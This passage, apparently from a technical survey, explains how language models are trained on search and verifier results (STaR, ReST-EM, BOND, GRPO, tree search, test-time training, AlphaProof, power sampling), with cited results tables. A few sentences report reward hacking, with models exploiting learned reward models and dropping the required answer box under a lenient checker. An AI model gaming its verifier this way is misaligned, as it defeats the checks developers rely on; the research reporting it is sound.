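In a maze game based on Pac-Man, Hamrick and her co-authors trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the real simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have given, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

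## Training language models on search results

In board games, expert iteration trains a network to predict the moves that a search selects. Language models can learn from search in a similar way, but the search is usually simpler. The model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted answers more likely.

### The ideal result

With an exact checker, best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one of the N attempts is correct. If the model's pass rate is p, the probability of that is

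$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If training made the model reproduce the output of best-of-N perfectly, its pass rate with a single attempt and no checker would rise from p to 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each further round of best-of-N and training would raise the remaining failure rate to the Nth power, so the pass rate after r rounds would be 1 − (1 − p)^(N^r). The table shows these pass rates for N = 16.

| Pass rate before training | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
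|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 98% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.26% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three rounds of training on search results take 48 attempts per problem and give the same result as best-of-4,096 sampling. The success rate stays at zero on any problem that the model never solves, because the search finds no correct answer to train on.

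Real training falls well short of this on new problems. In the earlier fraction problem, the model trains on the solutions the checker picked out, which all end in 14. Training on them helps with the next equation only if they share something that also applies there. The model will do better on new equations if it learns to multiply both terms when it expands a bracket, but not if it only learns to answer 14.

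Hard problems supply very little training data. A model that makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems produces about 8,000 correct solutions if its pass rate is 50%, but only about 16 if its pass rate is 0.1%. Unless the developer corrects for this imbalance, training mostly reinforces what the model could already do. Some accepted solutions also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and training makes that reasoning more likely.

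### Fine-tuning on checked samples

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs a set of problems with known answers but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. The program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
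4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on everything the program kept, and the new model starts the next round.

The third step can help with problems the model never solves by sampling, because the answer key supplies the correct answer. But it can also lead the model to generate a false justification for an answer it couldn't have reached on its own.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, its accuracy with a single answer rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training on the correct options alone, without reasoning, raised it to 60.0%, so the reasoning accounts for about a third of the gain. On the GSM8K word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. A blind guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five, so a lot of unsound reasoning could have led to the right option and entered the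 training data.

ReST-EM, a Google DeepMind method from 2023, drops the hints and has the model write more solutions, dozens for each problem. The program keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on them. On MATH, results on unseen problems improved for more than one round. On programming problems, nearly all of the gain came in the first round. Later rounds lowered the test scores while results on the training problems kept improving, which is consistent with the model memorising solutions.

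Both methods throw wrong answers away, so the model never gets a direct signal to avoid a common mistake.

### Distilling best-of-N

BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains a model to match the answers that best-of-N would select using a learned reward model. Pier Giuseppe Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024.

Let u(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than answer y. If no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies the probability of y by N u(y)^(N−1), as in the calculation of its divergence above. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the base model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from the best-of-N distribution is

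$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log u(y)] - \log N$$

The last term is constant. Dividing the rest by N − 1 and reversing the sign shows that matching best-of-N means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log u(y)] - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Training a model to copy best-of-N outputs is equivalent to reinforcement learning with reward log u(y) and a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty's weight is 1/15 for N = 16 and 1/255 for N = 256. Because log u(y) depends only on how an answer ranks, it doesn't matter whether the reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000.

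In practice, BOND has to estimate u(y) by sampling more answers from the base model and counting how many score lower. This takes a lot of compute when N is large, so BOND can instead distil best-of-2 repeatedly, each time from a more recent version of the model. Ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024. With a learned reward model, though, each round also pushes the model further towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Sessa and colleagues tested BOND with learned reward models, so their results don't show how close training can come to the ideal pass rates in the table.

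### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR trains the model on both its successes and its failures, and samples new attempts from the current model throughout training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that started most of the recent work.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run that used GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and an automatic check assigns each a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 2 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers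 it in the wrong ones, with limits on how far the model can move.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. At a pass rate of 0.1%, this happens to more than 98% of groups of 16. The model also learns nothing from questions it always gets right.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised the trained model's accuracy to 86.7%. Most of the improvement therefore required no search outside the model.

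But the answers also became much longer during training, as the model began to check its work and try alternatives. The trained model used more inference compute than the base model, so the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% overstates the improvement at equal compute. Another DeepSeek comparison suggests that length wasn't the only cause. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, DeepSeek-R1, the finished version with several further stages of training, solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711. Voting over 16 answers barely helped GPT-4o, although it then used more tokens than DeepSeek-R1. The two models have different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR. A higher pass rate also doesn't establish that training adds abilities, and Yue and colleagues have disputed that it does.

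RLVR can also teach a model to exploit the verifier. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it found that models exploited them in large training runs. Even a simple checker can have side effects. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a checker that accepted the last number in a solution if the model hadn't put its answer in the required box. Over time, models stopped using the box. A stricter checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

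### Tree search as the teacher

Unlike sampling whole answers, tree search can spend more attempts on promising partial solutions and estimate which steps helped. In ReST-MCTS*, from Dan Zhang and colleagues (2024), a process reward model guides the search. The method then uses the finished tree to score each step by how well it leads towards the known answer. Correct solutions train the policy, the step scores train the process reward model, and the next search uses both updated models. In the researchers' tests, this trained better models than ReST-EM did. However, if the step scores are wrong, the next search favours the wrong branches and produces biased data for the following round.

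rStar-Math, which Xinyu Guan and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, adds a check on individual steps. The model writes each step in words and as Python code, and the search drops steps whose code doesn't run. Steps get higher values if more of the solutions that pass through them end correctly. These values are noisy, so the process reward model learns only to rank clearly good steps above clearly bad ones. The policy trains on the solutions with the highest values.

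rStar-Math raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0% after four rounds of training, using a test-time search over 64 candidate solutions per problem. Without search, the trained model scored 78.4% with a single answer, so a little over a third of the 31-point gain came from test-time search. The first round used solutions from a model with 236 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the student, and raised the single-answer score to 69.6%. The next three rounds, in which the small model learned from its own searches, added about nine points.

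DeepSeek tried a training loop modelled on AlphaZero and abandoned it. A value model guided MCTS to answers, the answers trained both the policy and the value model, and the process repeated. DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has legal moves, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could add at each point, and the search then got stuck in local optima. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model that judged partial solutions accurately enough, so it couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's repeated improvement.

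DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't rule out the approach, and that MCTS can still help at inference time when paired with a value model trained beforehand. Systems that write formal proofs, such as AlphaProof, avoid part of the problem because software can check every step exactly.

More recent methods put tree search inside RLVR. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it only on problems that the model solves in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, since searching every problem would take too much compute. If the search finds a correct solution, the method raises the value assigned to each of its steps. If it finds none, the method trains against the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. It also stores correct solutions to problems that remain difficult, so it doesn't have to search for them again.

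A DeepSearch model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time. Wu et al. report that this took 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than extended RLVR training. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the saving applies only to the additional training.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) cites less favourable results, in which training with tree search brought only modest gains over GRPO-style methods and one tree-based method, TreePO, performed about as well as GRPO. The paper suggests that tree search wastes effort because it counts visits to each branch separately, so it doesn't apply what it finds in one branch to another that expresses the same idea in different words.

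### Tree-style rewards at equal compute

Singh and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They tested the basic operation of MCTS, judging a partial solution by completing it several times, but didn't run the full search. They cut each solution at five points and had the model write up to four continuations from every cut. The value of a partial solution was the share of its continuations that ended correctly. They then credited each segment by how much it raised or lowered this value, whereas plain GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit.

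With four continuations per cut, 91% of all generated tokens went into continuations. The extra information made each update more useful. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on unseen MATH problems than with plain GRPO. But for the same number of generated tokens, training ran for 584 updates with plain GRPO and only 50 with the richer reward. The table shows results from 12 repetitions of the training with different random seeds.

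| Continuations per cut | Accuracy relative to plain GRPO, same tokens (points) | Accuracy relative to plain GRPO, same training time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because a computer can generate many continuations in parallel and doesn't have to train on them. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues allowed longer solutions and gave each method as much time as plain GRPO needed to use its token budget. The version with four continuations still finished 3.3 points behind plain GRPO. A version adapted from tree-search methods, which also trained on the continuations, finished 5.2 points behind. The two best variants trailed by 1.1 points, though one of these differences could have been chance.

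These results are strong evidence against judging a training method by its gain per update. They are weaker evidence about large reasoning models, because the models tested had at most four billion parameters and wrote at most 768 tokens per solution. When a solution runs to tens of thousands of tokens, a single reward at the end gives little information about any one step, so estimating the value of each step might help more. The experiments also measured how well continuations assign credit, whereas DeepSearch mainly uses its tree to find solutions that ordinary sampling misses. No one seems to have compared full MCTS training with RLVR at equal compute on a large model.

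A less compute-intensive method did help some models. Singh and colleagues predicted the pass rate on 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those nearest 50%, where a group of answers is most likely to contain both successes and failures. At equal token budgets, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but did not significantly help the other four on the same range of problems. Doubling plain GRPO's initial learning rate came within half a point of both gains. A small advantage for a more elaborate method may therefore mean only that the researchers didn't tune the baseline.

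### Copying a teacher or learning from a verifier

Once a large model has learned to reason, smaller models can learn from its outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps to test whether the smaller model could learn to reason without R1's examples.

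| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 32B, own RLVR | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 52.7% |

The distilled 7B model beat the 32B model that had learned from its own attempts. Voting can also change how models compare. With one attempt, the distilled 32B model led the distilled 7B model by 17 points, but they tied when each answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts.

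DeepSeek's comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation is the better choice for a developer who already has the teacher, but it can't produce the first strong model. DeepSeek concludes that further progress may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. In early experiments, its small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, gained little from RLVR. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their reasoning didn't improve.

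Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They compare a learner that imitates n correct solutions with one that gets only correctness labels for n of the base model's attempts. Each solution may use up to H tokens and scores higher the sooner it reaches the right answer.

Imitation is difficult because correct solutions vary. One correct solution to the fraction problem might take five lines, while another first arrives at 7, checks it, backtracks and then finds 14. The imitator has no signal that the shorter one is better. Setlur and colleagues prove that when solutions vary enough, any imitator's shortfall from the best available policy can be on the order of H/√n. A simple method that learns a verifier and then optimises against it has a shortfall of at most the order of H/n.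 If H and n both increase fourfold, H/√n doubles and H/n stays the same.

The proof requires the base model to produce better-than-average solutions reasonably often. If the model almost never solves a problem, a verifier has little to reward. The proof also assumes that the teacher being imitated stays fairly close to the base model. DeepSeek trained its student models to imitate a far stronger model, so its results don't contradict the theorem.

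The experiments only partly test the claim about training. Reinforcement learning beat imitation on an artificial task with GPT-2, except when the base model's solutions varied little. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues compared imitation with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning with long answers would have required too much compute. Best-of-N needed about an eighth of the tokens to match the accuracy of the model trained by imitation. But best-of-N doesn't change the policy and uses the verifier on every question, so the result doesn't show that training would have improved the model by the same amount. Imitation was about two points better on problems whose solutions varied little, and best-of-N was nearly five points better on those whose solutions varied most.

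### Learning from the model's own successes

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a hint the student doesn't, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student generated. This gives a signal for every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole answer.

*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions by looking up documents, the "search" in the method's name. Each cycle begins with a round of GRPO. The trained model then attempts each question five times, and the program picks the correct attempt with the fewest lookups. The teacher sees the queries from this attempt but not the documents or the answer. After the student has learned to match the teacher, the next round of GRPO begins.

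Liang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters over three cycles. Its average score on seven sets of questions rose from 41.5% after the first round of GRPO to 44.0%. In each test, the model gave one answer per question and could look up documents.

| Training of the 3B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 42.6% |
| GRPO with fine-tuning on the successful attempts | 42.8% |
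| GRPO with one self-distillation stage at the end | 43.2% |
| GRPO alternating with self-distillation | 44.0% |
| The same, but the teacher also sees the documents and the answer | 42.0% |

GRPO alone peaked at 42.7% when it ran for as many steps as the full method, so extra training steps don't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts added almost nothing, although the attempts came from the same model. Fine-tuning trains the student to repeat particular successful texts, whereas self-distillation corrects the student in situations that its own choices lead to. But the differences are small. One of the seven test sets has only 125 questions, so nine more correct answers there would raise the average by a full point. Self-distillation also beat fine-tuning on the larger sets of simpler questions, but by less than a point.

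The gains shrank from cycle to cycle, from 0.6 points in the first self-distillation stage to 0.3 in the last. Distilling for too long also harmed the next round of GRPO. When Liang and colleagues let the second stage run to the end, the model reached 43.8%, but the following round lowered it to 43.2%. GRPO learns by comparing a model's attempts, so it needs them to differ. Stopping earlier gave a more varied model, which reached 43.7% after the next round.

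The last row of the table points to a more general danger: the teacher may have information that the student lacks. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such information on a model that searches the web. When the model was given key pieces of evidence, its accuracy rose from 46% to 82%, and it took 3.5 steps per question instead of 17.7. A student that copies this teacher learns to stop searching early without the evidence that made it safe to do so. Direct copying did worse than GRPO alone.

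*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Sun, Mao et al., 2026) found the same bias in individual decisions. The study examined 396 lookups that had helped a student reach the right answer. When the teacher already knew the relevant fact, it assigned a lower probability to 63% of these lookups.

Wu and Kuang's team used the reward to determine whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and used the teacher only to adjust the size of the update at each step of a failed attempt. After 100 training steps, their model matched or surpassed one trained with GRPO for 200, and each training step took only about 5% more compute. But the evidence given to the teacher came from a stronger outside model, so the gain didn't come from the model's own attempts alone.

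## Updating the weights while searching on one problem

Test-time training updates the model's weights during the search, whereas the methods in the previous section finish training before the user asks a question. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. The updated model then attempts the same problem again.

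The training usually adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and changes only those, so deleting the adapter restores the base model.

### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, keeps the weights of its language models fixed. It stores past attempts with their scores, selects some of them by rules modelled on evolution, and puts them into the next prompt. A good idea can influence later attempts only through the prompt, which is limited in length.

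*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which stores earlier attempts and also trains the model on them. The method requires problems with a continuous score, such as a program's running time, and the goal is to beat the best known solution.

Standard reinforcement learning, including RLVR, maximises the average reward, which can be the wrong goal for such problems. Suppose one way of writing a program always scores 0.7, while a riskier way scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0.2 otherwise. If the record is 0.9, only the risky way can beat it, but its average is just 0.28, so standard training would abandon it. For each starting point, TTT-Discover instead maximises

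$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where R is the score and β determines how much the highest scores count. At β = 2 the safe way still comes out ahead, but above about 7.6 the risky way does. As β grows, the objective depends more and more on the best score alone. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small one gives too weak a signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point by limiting how far the reweighted attempts may diverge from the current policy.

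An attempt can start from any stored solution. TTT-Discover chooses among them with a version of the PUCT formula that AlphaZero uses to choose moves. It replaces a move's average value with the best score reached by any attempt that started from a stored solution, and the move's probability under the policy with a weight based on that solution's rank among the others. Starting from stored solutions lets the model develop a solution over many attempts instead of in a single answer.

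### What TTT-Discover found

A full run with the open model gpt-oss-120b consists of 50 rounds, each with 512 attempts and one training step, and costs about $500 per problem. The table compares its results with those from 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, as many as in a full run.

| Task | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600, fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
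| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

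The goal in the Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as rarely as possible. Independent sampling already beat AlphaEvolve's result, and it accounts for more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also used older models, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of training.

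TTT-Discover also beat earlier methods at removing noise from single-cell biology data and narrowly beat the best result in a scheduling contest. In a second GPU competition, it did no better than the human winner.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the GPU program. The table shows the runtime of the fastest program from each run, in microseconds, as measured by their own evaluator.

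| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts reuse earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reuse alone cut the running time by 61%, while weight updates alone cut it by only 1.5%. When added to reuse, updates cut the remaining time by 42%, enough to beat the best human program. This gain depended on the special objective, since training on the average reward with reuse gave a running time of 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than reuse without training. These are single runs on one task, and more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

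Later systems have passed most of these records, some without changing any weights. *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares TTT-Discover with SimpleTES, which searches with the same gpt-oss-120b model but keeps its weights fixed. SimpleTES did better on six of the seven tasks both attempted. Some of the margins are tiny, and the comparison doesn't equalise compute. Still, it shows that a well-designed search can reach this level without test-time training.

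### A small model on programming problems

*Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) applies test-time training to problems with known solutions, and tests it mainly with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In each round, tree search produces three programs and scores each by the share of visible tests it passes. If none passes them all, GRPO uses these scores to update an adapter, and the search continues with the changed model for up to 20 rounds. A separate set of hidden tests determines whether the final program is correct.

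On 175 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, the model solved 48 (27.43%) with one attempt. Tree search with fixed weights raised this to 65 (37.14%), and updating the weights during search raised it to 87 (49.71%). The average over eight runs was almost the same.

This comparison somewhat favours weight updates because they make each round take about two and a half times as long, and the search with fixed weights didn't get the extra time. A stronger search method with fixed weights, RethinkMCTS, scored 44.12%, which reduces the advantage of weight updates from 12.6 points to 5.6. However, Jiao and colleagues estimate that on an earlier version of the benchmark, Policy of Thoughts used over a third less compute than RethinkMCTS, even with training included.

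Widening the search improved the results further, but at a rapidly rising cost. All the versions in the next table include weight updates.

| Programs per round | Accuracy | Time per round (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 49.7% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 54.9% | 2.37 |
| 16 | 55.4% | 3.98 |
| 32 | 56.6% | 8.75 |

Going from 3 programs to 8 took five times as long and added about five points of accuracy. Going from 8 to 32 took almost four times as long again and added less than two points. Changing the weights raised accuracy but didn't remove the diminishing returns.

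Search and weight updates together also raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 40.2% to 62.3%, and a four-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning from 55.2% to 63.7%. But Jiao and colleagues measured the effect of weight updates separately only for the small model without long reasoning, so the results don't show how much the updates add for stronger models.

### Practising on variants of a hard problem

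As in RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so test-time training is difficult to use on hard formal proofs. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, addresses this by training on related problems that it can solve.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a system in which a network with three billion parameters suggests proof steps and estimates how many remain, and a tree search uses both. When the search fails on a problem, a Gemini language model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. For a theorem about all whole numbers, one variant might cover only the even ones. A program creates more variants by altering the theorem's assumptions or goals, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on the variants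 and the original problem in an AlphaZero-style loop, learning only from successful proofs and disproofs.

The table shows the share of problems solved. A TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's machine-learning chips.

| Method | Compute per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
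| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The jump from search to training came with a 100-fold increase in compute, from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days. Between the first two rows, each tenfold increase in search compute added a little over four percentage points. If that rate had continued, tree search would have reached 52% and 48% with 50 TPU-days, and 56% and 53% with 500, close to what training achieved. Gains from search often shrink at large budgets, so training on variants may well have helped, but the table can't show by how much.

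At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. Together with a separate system for geometry, it earned enough points for a silver medal.

### Training the solver or training its guide

Feedback from a search can also change the instructions and tools a model works with. Ma and colleagues call these the harness, which includes the prompt, helper programs and rules for restarting a stalled search. In HarnessTTT, a model called the proposer writes harnesses, and a solver with fixed weights uses them to attempt the problem. HarnessTTT then trains the proposer on the solver's scores.

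On the Erdős problem and the second autocorrelation inequality, Ma and colleagues compared this with training the solver itself and with adding feedback to the proposer's context without training either model. All three methods started from the same model and had 320 runs. The scores below are normalised.

| What the feedback changes | Erdős problem after 128 runs | Autocorrelation inequality after 128 runs |
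|---|---|---|
| Proposer's weights | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Proposer's context | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Solver's weights | Too low for the published chart | 0.26 |

Training the proposer also gave the best final result on both problems. But the solver had only 320 runs to learn from, one eightieth of the attempts in a full TTT-Discover run, and the comparison has no reported repeats. The comparison suggests that a better harness helps sooner when attempts are scarce, though it doesn't show which method would do better with a much larger budget.

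### Does anything carry over to other problems?

Test-time training usually changes the weights only temporarily. Policy of Thoughts deletes its adapter after each problem, AlphaProof trains a specialist copy of its network, and TTT-Discover returns the best solution instead of a model for later use. So none of the gains above shows that the base model became better at new problems.

In their one direct test of transfer, Jiao and colleagues kept the adapter from one problem to the next instead of resetting it, and accuracy fell from 49.71% to 44.3%. Both versions trained on each new problem, so the difference suggests that updates from earlier problems did more harm than good. The version that kept its adapter still beat tree search with fixed weights, which scored 37.14%, but it was also training on the current problem. A test of lasting improvement would have to freeze the accumulated adapter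 before giving the model new problems.

The failure to transfer may also be due to settings chosen for quick adaptation to one problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a single problem improved a model's results on others from the same dataset. In AlphaProof's benchmark runs, one network trained on variants of many target problems at once. Practice for one target may have helped with another, but the reported solve rates don't measure this effect separately.

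AlphaProof's main training, which uses the same kind of loop on about 80 million formal statements, produced lasting improvement. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more search. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, the same compute as working on 160 hard problems for 500 TPU-days each.

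The output of a search can be easier to reuse than the changed weights. TTT-Discover timed its GPU programs on only one type of chip during training, but its best program also beat the human entries on three others. Ma and colleagues gave harnesses developed with a nine-billion-parameter model to five other models, and each model's average score rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points. The tasks stayed the same, so the gains show transfer to other models but not to new problems.

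There is even less evidence about forgetting. Deleting an adapter protects the base model, but the model could still get worse at other tasks while the adapter is active. Jiao and colleagues claim that the adapted model keeps its general reasoning ability, but they don't report a test of this. The main results for TTT-Discover, AlphaProof and HarnessTTT don't include one either.

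## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

A model that solves more problems after training on search results may have gained an ability, or it may just find more reliably what it could already find in a few hundred attempts. One way to tell the difference is to compare the base and trained models' coverage, the share of the same problems each solves at least once in k attempts, as k grows. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model's lead disappears once the base model has enough attempts to find the same answers. If training adds abilities, the trained model keeps solving problems that the base model doesn't solve at any k that is practical to run.

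The test needs an upper limit on k, the number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, the base model would eventually write every answer, so no training could count as adding an ability.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models trained with RLVR. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems. They tested other models on programming and on mathematics with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost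 every problem that the trained model solved.

In one reinforcement learning run, accuracy with a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. All of them left single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's coverage with 256 attempts, so training made only part of the base model's existing ability reliable. By contrast, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts tested, presumably because DeepSeek-R1's outputs contained methods that the base model lacked.

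Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable each token of the trained model's answers was to the base model, and found the answers about as predictable as the more likely of the base model's own. This is weaker evidence than the coverage curves, because it comes from only two problems and because a model can predict most of an answer's tokens well yet rarely get every step right.

### Sharpening

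If all the correct answers come from the base model, training can still change how likely the model is to give each answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes this as sharpening, which means shifting probability towards answers that the model itself rates highly. The paper's simplest rating is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. This is easy to calculate for any given answer, but finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search. Training does that search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

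Sharpening, which shifts probability toward a model's most likely solutions, helps only when the most likely one is correct. If a model writes one correct solution 4% of the time and spreads the other 96% evenly over 960 wrong ones, each wrong solution has a probability of 0.1%. A single attempt is usually wrong, although the correct solution is by far the most likely. Raising every solution's probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives the correct one more than 99.9%. But if one of the wrong solutions has a probability of 5%, the same operation gives it 71% and the correct solution 29%.

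Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the improvement without the repeated sampling. The process used no outside checker, so it could not have added information to the model. In their theory, this fine-tuning works only if the base model already assigns enough probability to good answers, though reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can relax this requirement.

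Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sharpening without training could match RLVR. Their method, power sampling, is designed to sample from the distribution in the example above, where each whole answer's probability is raised to the fourth power. It repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities.

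Lowering the temperature isn't equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole solutions, because it sharpens each token separately. Suppose opening A leads to one solution, which has a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three solutions with 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings and rescaling them to sum to 100% makes B more likely, at 69%. Doing the same to whole solutions makes A more likely, at 57%, because A leads to the single most likely solution.

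The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO training on MATH problems as the comparison.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Model trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

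Lowering the base model's sampling temperature is enough to reproduce two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH, so ordinary sampling is a poor baseline. Power sampling comes closer to GRPO's gain, and with many attempts its coverage matches the base model's, while GRPO's levels off. But power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as a normal answer, so the trained model is still better at an equal inference budget. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

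The method seems to help less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The model solved 10.0% of them, the same as with ordinary sampling and slightly less than the 11.1% it solved by always taking the most likely token. The method also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

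Coverage also counts lucky guesses, which matter more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time.

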